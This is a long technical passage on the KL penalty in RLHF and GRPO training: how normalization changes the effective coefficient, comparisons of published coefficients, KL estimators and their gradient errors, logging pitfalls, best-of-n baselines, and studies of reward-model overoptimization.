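E[r]/s − β · KL

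and multiplying by s gives E[r] − βs · KL. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, accordingly interpret βs as the effective coefficient. Multiplying the rewards by ten now has no effect, because s also grows tenfold. The β in GRPO is a price in standard deviations of the current policy's reward on that prompt.

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, s = √(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's success rate on the prompt. The effective coefficient is then largest at p = 0.5 and falls toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

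Small groups weaken this effect. If all responses in a group have the same reward, their advantages are zero and only the penalty acts. At a success rate of 99%, this happens in 85% of groups of 16. Averaging the gradient over all possible groups gives an effective coefficient of β · p(1 − p) divided by the average value of s.

| Success rate on the prompt | Effective coefficient, very large groups | Groups of 16 |
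|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50β | 0.52β |
| 10% or 90% | 0.30β | 0.35β |
| 1% or 99% | 0.10β | 0.27β |

With groups of two, the division discards even more information. Vojnovic and Yun point out that the advantages are then always +1 and −1, whether the two rewards differ by 0.01 or by 100.

The effective coefficient, βs, changes during training because the success rate does. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, models training as rounds in which the policy reaches the penalized optimum exactly. Each round sets the log odds of success to the reference's log odds plus 1/(βs), where s is the reward's standard deviation at the previous round's success rate. Suppose β = 1 and the reference succeeds 20% of the time. With raw rewards, the optimum succeeds 40% of the time. With GRPO's division by s, the success rate reaches 75% in the first round, falls to 72% in the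 next, and settles at 68%. If a policy got above about 93.5%, it would not return to 68%, because s would shrink and weaken the effective penalty, and each round would bring the success rate closer to 100%.

At the usual coefficients, the exact optimal policy is nearly always right on any prompt the reference sometimes solves. Mroueh also trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems at β = 0.1, and its average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. That is far short of the optimum, so for such a run the effective coefficient describes how strongly the penalty pulls the policy toward the reference, not where the policy is when training ends. The KL estimator that GRPO commonly uses also changes the exact shape of the target.

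One argument for letting the coefficient vary between prompts, as standardizing rewards effectively does, is that every prompt then gets nearly the same KL budget when β is large. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) shows that at large β the target's divergence is about p(1 − p)/(2β²) with raw 0/1 rewards and 1/(2β²) with standardized ones, where p is the reference's success rate on the prompt. With a single β on raw rewards, a prompt that the reference solves 1% of the time gets about one twenty-fifth of the divergence of a prompt it solves half the time, whereas standardizing makes the two about equal. The approximation fails at small β, because a policy that is always right on a prompt has a divergence of at least log(1/p), which differs widely between prompts.

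*Plan-R1* (2025), on planning routes for self-driving cars, argues against dividing by s. Its reward drops to zero when a planned route leads to a collision, so groups that include dangerous routes have the widest spread of rewards. Dividing by s gives these groups less weight, although they matter most, and makes the penalty strongest relative to their rewards. *Plan-R1* divides by a fixed constant, c, instead. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, so s is at most 0.5, and dividing by it at least doubles them. The team had tuned β with that amplification, and removing it without a replacement would let the penalty dominate. Dividing by c makes the effective coefficient βc, so c affects the optimal policy whenever there is a penalty. The paper's statement that c has no such effect is true only without one.

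Recipes published in 2026 scale rewards differently. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the standard form, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation and leaves the KL term unscaled, so the table above applies directly. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) compares this with dividing by one standard deviation for all prompts, which would give every prompt the same effective coefficient, though that coefficient could still drift as the overall spread of rewards changed. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) uses a running average for this shared standard deviation. On one of its models, switching from GRPO's scaling made no difference beyond the variation between random seeds, but the recipe has no KL term, so this result is not evidence about the effective coefficient.

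The simplest alternative is to subtract the group's mean without dividing. Vojnovic and Yun show that this multiplies the reward term by 1 − 1/G for groups of size G, because each response's own reward is part of the mean. The effective coefficient is then β · G/(G − 1), or 1.07β for groups of 16.

### Where the penalty enters and how length matters

The modified reward, r − β · log(π/π_ref), applies one penalty to the whole response, with coefficient β. Many systems based on PPO, including InstructGPT, instead give each token a reward of −β times its own log-ratio and add the reward-model score at the last token. If later rewards are not discounted, the token penalties add up to the same total, so the coefficient is again β.

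Under both placements, long responses incur large penalties if the policy keeps diverging throughout them. At an average divergence of 0.01 nats per token, the total is 0.75 nats for a 75-token summary and 100 nats for a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. With β = 0.05, the penalties are about 0.04 and 5 units of reward. If the reward for a correct answer is only 1, the penalty for the reasoning exceeds it. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) warns that the penalty could stop a model from learning to reason at length for this reason. However, extra tokens add nothing to the penalty where the policy gives them the same probabilities as the reference does.

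In GRPO, the code usually averages the separate KL term over tokens. The coefficient depends on whether the code also averages the reward term. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* gives an objective that sums both terms over a response's tokens and divides both by the response's length, L, so L cancels from their ratio and the coefficient stays at βs. Short responses still count for more in each update because their terms are divided by a smaller L.

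If the code averages the KL over tokens but applies the reward to the whole response, each nat of KL in the response lowers the objective by β/L, where L is the response length in tokens. For a 1,000-token response, a nominal coefficient of 0.05 is then effectively 0.00005.

| Placement of the KL term | Whole-response coefficient |
|---|---|
| Whole log-ratio subtracted from the reward | β |
| Log-ratio of each token as a reward, no discounting | β |
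| Separate loss term, reward and KL terms both divided by L | β |
| Separate loss term, only the KL divided by L | β/L |
| Either separate term, with only the rewards divided by s | The value above, multiplied by s |

A KL penalty in a separate loss term is only partly equivalent to one in the reward. An early token can lead the policy into text where it later diverges more from the reference. When the penalty is part of the reward, the early token is also penalized for that later divergence. A separate loss term usually adjusts the probabilities at each position without accounting for their effect on later positions.

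The order of operations also matters. If the code subtracts the penalty from the reward before group normalization, it divides both by the same number, and their ratio remains β for every prompt. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls this a mistake because it weights the penalty by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which varies across prompts and over training. The paper treats GRPO's rescaled reward as the true objective and argues for a penalty that is constant relative to it. But subtracting the penalty before normalization is correct for someone who wants a fixed penalty per nat in units of the original reward.

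### Published coefficients

The values below come from the works above and from Lambert, who lists settings in 2026 training code and recipes. TRL is Hugging Face's library for this kind of training, and open-instruct is an open-source training codebase.

| Recipe | Stated β | One unit of reward | Where the penalty enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | 0.1 | One standard deviation under the reference | Reward |
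| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 0.03 | The same | Reward |
| InstructGPT | 0.02 | One unit of log odds of a labeler's preference | Reward, per token |
| *Llama 2*, 7 and 13 billion parameters | 0.01 | One standard deviation after whitening | Reward |
| *Llama 2*, 34 and 70 billion parameters | 0.005 | The same | Reward |
| Lee and colleagues | 0.05 (standard form 0.053) | Log odds of an AI preference, or half the range of a rating | Loss |
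| TRL's default for GRPO, early 2025 | 0.04 | One standard deviation within the group | Loss |
| Mroueh, grade-school math | 0.1 | One standard deviation within the group | Loss |
| open-instruct, 2026 | 0.05 | Depends on the reward and normalization chosen | Loss |
| GLM-5, Kimi K2 to K3, and TMax, 2026 | 0 | Any | None |

The coefficients in this table are not all in the same reward units, so only zero means the same thing in every row. TRL's default of 0.04 is therefore not necessarily twice as strict as InstructGPT's 0.02. On a 0/1 reward, TRL's 0.04 equals 0.02 of the reward for a correct answer when the policy succeeds half the time, and less at other success rates. InstructGPT's 0.02 is in units of log odds. Converting one into the other requires knowing how widely the rewards vary. Comparisons within one paper are safer. The larger Llama 2 models had half the coefficient of the smaller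 ones, in the same nominal unit. If the rewards were normally distributed, halving the coefficient would quadruple the optimal policy's divergence from the reference.

### Converting a coefficient

Three steps put most settings on a common scale.

1. Write what the code maximizes for one prompt as a · E[r] − b · KL, where r is the reward before any normalization and KL is the divergence of the whole response in nats.
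2. Divide b by a. This gives the standard coefficient in units of the original reward.
3. Divide the result by the standard deviation of r among the reference's responses to the same prompt. The final number has no unit, so it can be compared across rewards.

If the developers replace the reference during training, the effective coefficient also depends on the number of rounds. Each round tilts the result of the previous one, so m complete rounds at the same β amount to a coefficient of β/m relative to the original reference. Song and Zhu trained for eight rounds at 0.375, which would amount to 0.047 if every round reached its optimum. Training stopped short of the optimum, so the coefficient they fitted to the trained models' behavior was 3.0 times the nominal value on one task and 3.5 times on the other.

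Suppose a team wants to move a PPO recipe with β = 0.02 and raw reward-model scores to GRPO, keeping the same reward model. The scores of the reference's responses to a typical prompt have a standard deviation of 1.25, so the PPO recipe's unit-free coefficient is 0.02/1.25 = 0.016. GRPO with large groups divides score differences by 1.25 at the start of training, so its β should be 0.016. A gap of 1 in the original score then becomes a gap of 0.8 in advantage, and 0.8/0.016 = 50, the same ratio as 1/0.02 in the PPO recipe.

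Copying 0.02 unchanged would make the penalty 25% stronger than in the PPO recipe, and using TRL's old default of 0.04 would make it 2.5 times as strong. If the code averaged only the KL over tokens and the responses were 200 tokens long, β would have to be 3.2 to match the recipe. The match also holds only at the start of training. If the standard deviation within groups falls to 0.5 as the policy improves, a β of 0.016 penalizes each nat of KL by only 0.008 units of the original score, and keeping the penalty at 0.02 would require raising β to 0.04.

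## Measuring the divergence and checking the trained policy against the optimum

Once the reward and β are on a known scale, they determine the policy that training should produce. To check how close a trained policy came to that optimum, a developer needs the policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference. The reward is easy to average, but the divergence is a sum over every possible response. There are too many responses to list, so practitioners estimate the divergence from the policy's own samples.

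### Three estimators

The direct way to measure the KL divergence is to average the log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), over many sampled responses. One can also work token by token. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that, without discounting, the KL over whole responses equals the expected sum of the KL divergences between the two models' next-token distributions along the response.

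Single log-ratios vary widely, and with few samples even their average can come out negative, as *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) points out. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares the log-ratio with two less noisy alternatives. Let ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a response or token y drawn from the policy. Then

k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½ · (log ρ)²

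k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

The first, k1, is the log-ratio, and its average is exactly the KL divergence. The average of k2 is a different divergence that nearly matches KL when the two policies are close. The third, k3, adds ρ − 1 to k1. The policy's average of ρ is Σ π · π_ref/π = 1, so the extra term doesn't change the mean, but it cancels much of the noise because ρ is large exactly when k1 is low. k3 is also never negative, because log ρ is never more than ρ − 1.

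In the example from the first section, the policy gives the cheerful continuation a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.2. The true divergence is 0.382 nats.

| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sample (ρ = 1/3) | 1.099 | 0.603 | 0.432 |
| Neutral sample (ρ = 2) | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| Average under the policy | 0.382 | 0.458 | 0.382 |
| Standard deviation of one sample | 0.878 | 0.178 | 0.061 |

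Here k2 is 20% too high on average. Getting a standard error of 0.01 nats takes about 7,700 samples with k1 and 38 with k3. Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the KL for k1 and 1.42 times for k3, while k2 was off by 0.2% on average. At a true KL of 0.5, k3 had less of an advantage, with a standard deviation 1.7 times the KL compared with 2 times for k1, and k2 was 25% too high on average.

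Schulman concluded that k3 looks strictly better than k2, but k3 can underestimate the KL when the policy has almost stopped giving a response that the reference gives often. Suppose the policy gives the cheerful continuation 99.9% of the time, so the true KL is 1.60. A cheerful sample has a k3 of 0.81 and a neutral one has a k3 of 792. There is a 90% chance that 100 samples include no neutral ones, in which case the k3 estimate is 0.81, about half the true value, while the k1 estimate is 1.61. If the policy never gives the neutral continuation, k3 stays at 0.81 however many samples one draws, because the average of ρ is then 0.2 instead of 1. For a policy that may have collapsed onto a few responses, k1 is the safer estimator.

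*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which samples responses as usual but computes the KL at each position exactly, over the whole vocabulary, instead of using only the sampled token. This removes the noise from sampling that token, leaving only the noise from sampling the text before it. The estimator requires memory for full next-token distributions. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, describe a cruder remedy used in AlpacaFarm, an open-source training platform that sets negative token log-ratios to zero. They note that this lowers the variance but biases the estimate. In the example, the average becomes 0.659, which is 73% too high.

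### A good estimate can give the wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, and an accurate estimate of the value doesn't guarantee an accurate gradient. A change in the policy's parameters affects the average of an estimator k in two ways. It changes the value of k for each response, and it changes how often the policy gives each response:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π]

When the code adds k to the loss, automatic differentiation computes only the first term. When the code subtracts k from the reward, the policy-gradient algorithm computes only the second. In the example, let θ be the log odds of the cheerful continuation. The true KL rises by 0.430 nats per unit of θ, and the six possible combinations give these gradients:

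| Estimator | Gradient when placed in the loss | Gradient when placed in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.430 |
| k2 | 0.430 | 0.087 |
| k3 | 0.400 | 0.030 |

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain the loss column. Differentiating k1 gives ∇log π, which averages to zero, so k1 in the loss adds noise without restraining the policy. Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient, even though k2 itself is biased. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). In a simulation with 100 possible responses, policies trained with k3 in the loss converged to the optimum for the reversed penalty rather than to π_β. Tang and Munos call this a bug and say it affects the TRL and open-instruct libraries.

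The value for k3 in the reward is small here, and it turns negative once the probability of the cheerful continuation passes about 0.66. Beyond that point, the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. At 99.9% cheerful, each neutral sample receives a penalty of 792β, so the policy learns to avoid the neutral continuation when it should be producing it more often.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. Runs with k3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely at every β from 0.05 to 1. Many runs with k1 in the loss were unstable. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for the Qwen model was 6% on mathematics and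 19% on college science questions outside the training domain. For the Llama model, the advantages were 16% and 4%.

The collapses are consistent with the sign reversal in the example, though Shah and colleagues attribute them more generally to high bias and variance. The advantage of k1 over k3 is harder to interpret because they compared the two at the same β, which doesn't produce the same divergence under both. Part of the difference may therefore come from one penalty being stronger.

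These errors may matter little when the penalty is weak or the divergence is small. Sun and colleagues also tried k3 in the reward with a 7-billion-parameter model at β = 0.02, and the model didn't collapse. It won 49.0% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, against 46.7% for k1 and 48.2% with no penalty. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model at β = 0.001 and found that k3 in the loss and the correct gradient produced similar curves of reward against KL. They suggest that the two directions of KL nearly coincide at low divergence. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence, the correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the KL, while k3 barely reduced it.

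Even when the gradient for each token is correct, it leaves out the token's effect on the text that follows. Tang and Munos include this effect by multiplying the gradient of each token's log-probability by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. In the imitation task, these whole-response gradients reduced the KL faster than the best token-level version.

### Errors that spoil a reading

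KL may be logged per token or per response, and multiplying the per-token figure by the average length doesn't always give the per-response figure. Suppose one response has 100 tokens at 0.05 nats each and another has 900 tokens at 0.01. Their totals are 5 and 9 nats, which average 7. Multiplying the average per-token figure by the average length gives 0.03 × 500 = 15 nats instead. It is better to sum the KL over each response's tokens first and then average the totals.

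Sampling and scoring at different temperatures also causes an error. A temperature below 1 raises every token probability to a power above 1 and renormalizes, which favors likely tokens. If the software samples at temperature 0.5 but scores both models at temperature 1, the policy in the example gives the cheerful continuation 69% of the time instead of 60%. The average of k1 is then 0.55 and that of k3 is 0.39, but neither is the KL divergence of either version of the policy. The policy at temperature 1 has a divergence of 0.38 from the reference. The cooled policy has a divergence of 0.57 from the original reference and 1.36 from a reference cooled the same way. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing the original model's logits by the temperature before training, so the reference, the policy and the samples all had the same temperature.

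The samples must come from the distribution whose probabilities enter the formula, a general rule that the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3_kl_token_estimate* gives for k3. On tokens sampled from another distribution, k3 estimates neither direction of KL. Large training systems easily break this rule because the sampler's probabilities differ from the trainer's. Zhang therefore logs the probabilities the sampler used, including the effect of temperature. However, if the logged probabilities and the reference's come from different engines, the numerical mismatch enters the KL. A systematic difference of 0.001 nats per token adds 10 nats over 10,000 tokens.

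Measuring against the wrong reference checkpoint can make a large divergence look small. Suppose training raises the probability of the cheerful continuation from 0.2 to 0.6, the developers reset the reference to that policy, and further training raises the probability to 0.8. The logged divergence is then 0.09 nats, while the divergence from the original model is 0.83. Adding the divergences from the two stages, 0.38 and 0.09, gives only 0.47, because KL divergences over successive stages of training don't generally sum to the total divergence.

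Two checks catch most of these errors. The first runs the whole pipeline on an untrained copy of the reference, where every log-ratio should be zero. This exposes a wrong checkpoint or mismatched engines, but not a temperature error, since identical models give a ratio of 1 on any sample. The second averages ρ. The mean should be 1, but in the temperature example it is 0.85. A mean well below 1 means either that the samples come from a different distribution or that the policy almost never produces some of the reference's responses. Lambert adds that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

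### Best-of-n as a yardstick

Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward, gives a sense of how much a nat is. Suppose no two responses have the same reward and no single response has a noticeable probability. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the reference's responses that score lower. Under the reference, u is uniform. The highest of n draws is below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and this is also the ratio of the best-of-n policy to the reference. Therefore

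KL = E[log(n·uⁿ⁻¹)] = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u]

For the highest of n draws, the average of log u is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

When responses can repeat or tie, this formula is only an upper bound, because the response depends on the rank u, and merging several ranks into one response can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami et al., 2024) proved this after many papers had used the formula as an equality. If no response has probability above δ under the reference and the rewards are all different, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 100 and δ = one in a million, that is about 0.02 nats.

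The formula can greatly overestimate the divergence when there are few possible responses or the reward is only 0 or 1. The last column below is for a reference that answers correctly half the time, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 otherwise. Once best-of-n nearly always finds a correct answer, more draws barely change the policy, and its divergence never exceeds log 2.

| n | Formula (nats) | Actual KL, half of answers correct (nats) |
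|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 0.69 |
| 1,100 | 6.00 | 0.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.69 |

Beirami and colleagues also propose a better estimate, which uses the reference's probability of the response that best-of-n selected. The estimate is close to the formula when that probability is tiny, but levels off when it is large, as the true KL does.

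OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simpler conversion. If a policy samples from the reference until a response falls in a chosen set, its KL is minus the log of that set's probability. So 5 nats corresponds to accepting only the top 0.7% of responses, and 10 nats to the top one in 22,000. The 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for their two style tasks match the KL of best-of-1,100 and best-of-60,000 sampling. Two policies with the same KL can still behave quite differently.

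Best-of-n comes close to the reward–KL frontier but falls below it. With the four responses worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, best-of-4 has a mean reward of 1.25 at a divergence of 0.52 nats, while the tilted optimum at the same divergence has 1.34. Using the formula's 0.64 nats instead would overstate the gap.

### Testing whether training reached the optimum

A developer can estimate the frontier without training anything. For one prompt, draw N responses from the reference, score them, and give each the weight that the tilted optimum would give it:

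vᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/β)

The optimal policy's mean reward is then about Σ vᵢrᵢ, and its KL from the reference is about Σ vᵢ log(N·vᵢ). The same N responses can be used for any β, so one batch is enough to estimate the whole curve of reward against KL. The weights must be normalized separately for each prompt, and the results then averaged over prompts at the same β.

Ziegler and colleagues ran this test in 2019 on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, using their sentiment classifier as the reward. After 2 million training episodes, the number used in their main experiments, the policies fell significantly short of the optimal reward at the same KL. Longer training largely closed the gap, so unfinished training was its main cause in that setup.

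Comparing rewards at equal KL tests whether a policy lies on the frontier, but a policy on the frontier may still be the optimum for a different β, for example because training stopped early. The identity from the second section detects both problems, since β · log Z minus the policy's penalized reward equals β times its divergence from π_β. In the four-response example at β = 1, the highest possible penalized reward, β · log Z, is 0.825. A trained policy with a mean reward of 1.10 and a KL of 0.38 from the reference has a penalized reward of 0.72, so its divergence from the optimum is about 0.1 nats.

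Several things can cause such a gap. If training is unfinished, more steps help. Gradient noise can leave a gap that more steps don't remove. In simulations by Tang and Munos, policies trained with correct gradients leveled off at a distance from π_β that shrank as they used more samples per update. A wrong KL gradient moves the policy toward a different target, and a network that can't represent π_β won't reach it however long it trains. Closing the gap improves only the score being optimized. In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, at a given KL, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but didn't measurably raise the gold reward.

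When a checker gives a reward of 0 or 1, the test needs only the reference's success rate on the prompt. Raising success from 20% to 40% requires a KL of at least 0.4 · ln 2 + 0.6 · ln 0.75 = 0.10 nats. If the measured KL is 5 nats, the other 4.9 come from shifts in probability among the correct answers or among the wrong ones, which don't affect the reward.

### Why reweighting fails at high KL

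The estimated KL, Σ vᵢ log(N·vᵢ), can't exceed log N. It reaches that value when one sample has all the weight, and lowering β further then changes nothing. The limit is 6.9 nats with 1,000 samples and 9.2 with 10,000. The estimate needs at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, samples per prompt to reach 10 nats.

The estimate becomes unreliable well before the limit, because the samples contain too few of the responses that the optimum is most likely to produce. Suppose rewards under the reference are normal with a standard deviation of 1. At 2 nats, the optimum's mean reward is 2 above the reference's, and about 230 of 10,000 samples score higher than that. At 4.5 nats, the mean is 3 above, and about 13 samples exceed it. At 8 nats, the mean is 4 above, and most batches of 10,000 contain no sample with a reward that high. Reweighting can't return a mean above the best sample's reward, so it underestimates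 the frontier in those batches.

Ziegler and colleagues found that their policies kept earning higher rewards at larger divergences, but they could not draw enough samples to compute the optimum there. If a trained policy appears to beat the estimated frontier by a clear margin, the sample used for the estimate was probably too small, or the policy's KL was measured incorrectly.

### What sweeps of β show

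Lowering β raises both the reward of the tilted optimum and its KL divergence from the reference. If reward and KL don't both rise as β falls across a sweep of trained policies, that points to a problem in training or measurement.

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. In a sweep with one run per coefficient, one β can therefore look better than another only because of its seed. Running several seeds per value and plotting reward against measured KL instead of β gives a clearer comparison.

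A faulty penalty can make a sweep over β misleading. In the sweeps by Shah and colleagues, the Llama model with k1 in the loss trained stably at β = 0.1 but not at 0.05, 0.3 or 1. The stable run was probably chance, not evidence that 0.1 is the ideal strength, because k1 in the loss has no restraining effect on average and β only scales the noise. With k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, task scores rose as β fell.

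Checkpoints from one run aren't a substitute for a sweep, because KL doesn't always keep rising during training. Lambert shows a run in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was trained at β = 0 for about a million episodes. The reward climbed while the KL rose and then fluctuated. A checkpoint from such a run can have the same KL as a tilted optimum but a lower reward.

### Previewing other coefficients without retraining

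A sweep of full training runs is expensive. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) shows how to approximate the policy for another coefficient from a model trained at one. The ratio π_β/π_ref is proportional to exp(r/β), so raising it to a power α gives exp(αr/β), which is the tilt for a coefficient of β/α:

π_(β/α) ∝ π_ref · (π_β/π_ref)^α

An α of 0 gives the reference, 1 gives the trained model, and 2 has the effect of halving the coefficient. At β = 0.5, the optimum gives the cheerful continuation a probability of 0.649. The odds of that continuation are 1.85 under the optimum and 0.25 under the reference, so α = 2 gives odds of 1.85²/0.25 = 13.6, or a probability of 0.93. This is exactly the optimum at β = 0.25.

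The formula is exact for whole responses, but the software applies it token by token. At each position, it combines the two models' logits, with weight α on the trained model and 1 − α on the reference, and renormalizes. The result can be far from the optimum when the value of an early token depends on a rare continuation. In the four-response example, the opening that leads to the responses worth 0 and 3 has probability 0.61 under the reference and 0.35 at β = 1. Extrapolating to β = 0.25 token by token lowers it to 0.02, but its probability under the true optimum is 0.85. The preview's mean reward is 1.97 instead of 2.84. Previewing β = 1 from a model at β = 0.25 gives that opening a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.35.

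I built that example to make early tokens misleading. The error is smaller when both models' next-token probabilities already reflect where each opening is likely to lead. The formula also assumes that the trained model is π_β. If training stopped short of π_β or overshot it, the preview scales that error too.

According to *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), running both models roughly doubles decoding time and memory. The paper's method trains the reference to match the combined next-token distribution, so only one model has to run afterwards. The procedure can be repeated to move further. The resulting model inherits the token-level approximation, so β/α is only a nominal coefficient until someone measures the model's reward and KL.

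## Choosing how much divergence the reward can bear

How much KL to allow depends on how far developers can trust the reward. The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes, and the gold reward is a score that represents what the developers want. As a policy moves away from its reference, the proxy reward usually keeps rising, while the gold reward often rises and then falls. The KL limit should be near the point where the gold reward peaks, but measuring the gold reward at every step is usually impractical.

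*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions, with a reward based on another model's grading of its answers against a checklist, or rubric. The trained model's gold score on a harder set of questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

### Why reward first rises with the square root of KL

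Early in training, reward tends to rise in proportion to √KL. Suppose the policy multiplies the reference's probability for each response by 1 + εg, where ε is small and g averages zero under the reference. The mean reward then changes by ε · Cov(r, g), which is proportional to ε. KL is zero at ε = 0 and can't be negative, so it starts out quadratic, as ½ε² · Var(g). Eliminating ε gives

gain ≈ corr(r, g) · σ · √(2 · KL)

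where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference. When g is the reward itself, this is the square-root law for normally distributed rewards. For small changes, however, it holds for any reward with finite variance. A divergence of 10 nats isn't a small change to a whole response, but over 200 tokens it is only 0.05 nats per token, which may be why the straight line often extends so far.

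By the same argument, if the policy tilts toward the proxy, the gold reward gains about ρ · σ_gold · √(2 · KL), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold rewards under the reference. With ρ = 0.6 and a KL of 0.5 nats, the proxy rises by one standard deviation and the gold reward by 0.6 of its own. The gap between them therefore grows from the start, even as both rise, so a growing gap doesn't by itself mean that training is doing harm.

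### The 2022 curves and where they peak

*Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022) measured the whole rise and fall. The OpenAI team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward, so that labels cost almost nothing. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of them. It then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with PPO and with best-of-n. Writing d for √KL and setting the reference's gold reward to zero, the team found that two formulas fit the results:

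best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

PPO: gold reward = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and proxies, and a larger b means an earlier decline. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Setting the derivative of the gold reward to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/(2b) as the maximum score.) For PPO, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b · d. With made-up constants of a = 1 for both methods, best-of-n with b = 0.25 peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, and PPO with b = 0.4 peaks at d of about 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

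The formulas also give the gain lost by missing the peak. As a share of the peak gain, the amount lost doesn't depend on a or b.

| KL relative to the KL at the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping at half the ideal KL does less harm than doubling it, so a developer who is unsure of the ideal should choose the lower budget.

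Larger proxies had a smaller b and a higher peak. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, so a larger policy didn't change the budget much. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a budget taken from a best-of-n experiment would stop PPO too early.

Training a new reward model partway through should help. If k reward models each cover an equal share of the distance d, and the constants stay the same, the PPO formula predicts an extra gain of b · d · ln k. This assumes that √KL adds up across rounds, and the team did not test the prediction.

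The team also varied the KL penalty coefficient β. At a given KL, the policy's gold reward was the same whatever the coefficient. The penalty made the run settle at a lower KL, much as stopping early would. The team cautioned that this result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Where it holds, a developer could get the same gold reward by training without a penalty and keeping an earlier checkpoint.

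*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used rubric rewards to train a 4-billion-parameter model on medical consultations. The model's score on the kind of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria, which training never used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Raising the KL penalty restored the score on the physician-written criteria only at strengths where the model stopped learning.

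A KL budget that worked on one task may be far too large for another. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions with GRPO fell from 50% to 33% accuracy on 84 held-out questions between steps 15 and 45, while the logged KL stayed below 0.01. GRPO code usually logs KL per token, so the divergence of a whole response may have been several nats. Even so, anyone watching the log for a large KL value would have missed the decline.

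### Methods that train directly on preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy without a separate reward model. The formula for the tilted optimum implies that the reward equals β · log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward in the usual loss for training a reward model on comparisons, so fitting the comparisons trains the policy. The policy has no explicit proxy score to exploit, but quality still peaks and then declines.

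Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. For all three methods, the models' win rates rose and then fell as √KL increased. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost immediately, and IPO was the least prone to decline.

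The PPO formula fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic in √KL, which is the best-of-n formula, did about equally well, so these fits give no reason to prefer either account of the decline. Runs with larger KL budgets often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. A developer who evaluates only the final model could therefore miss the best checkpoint.

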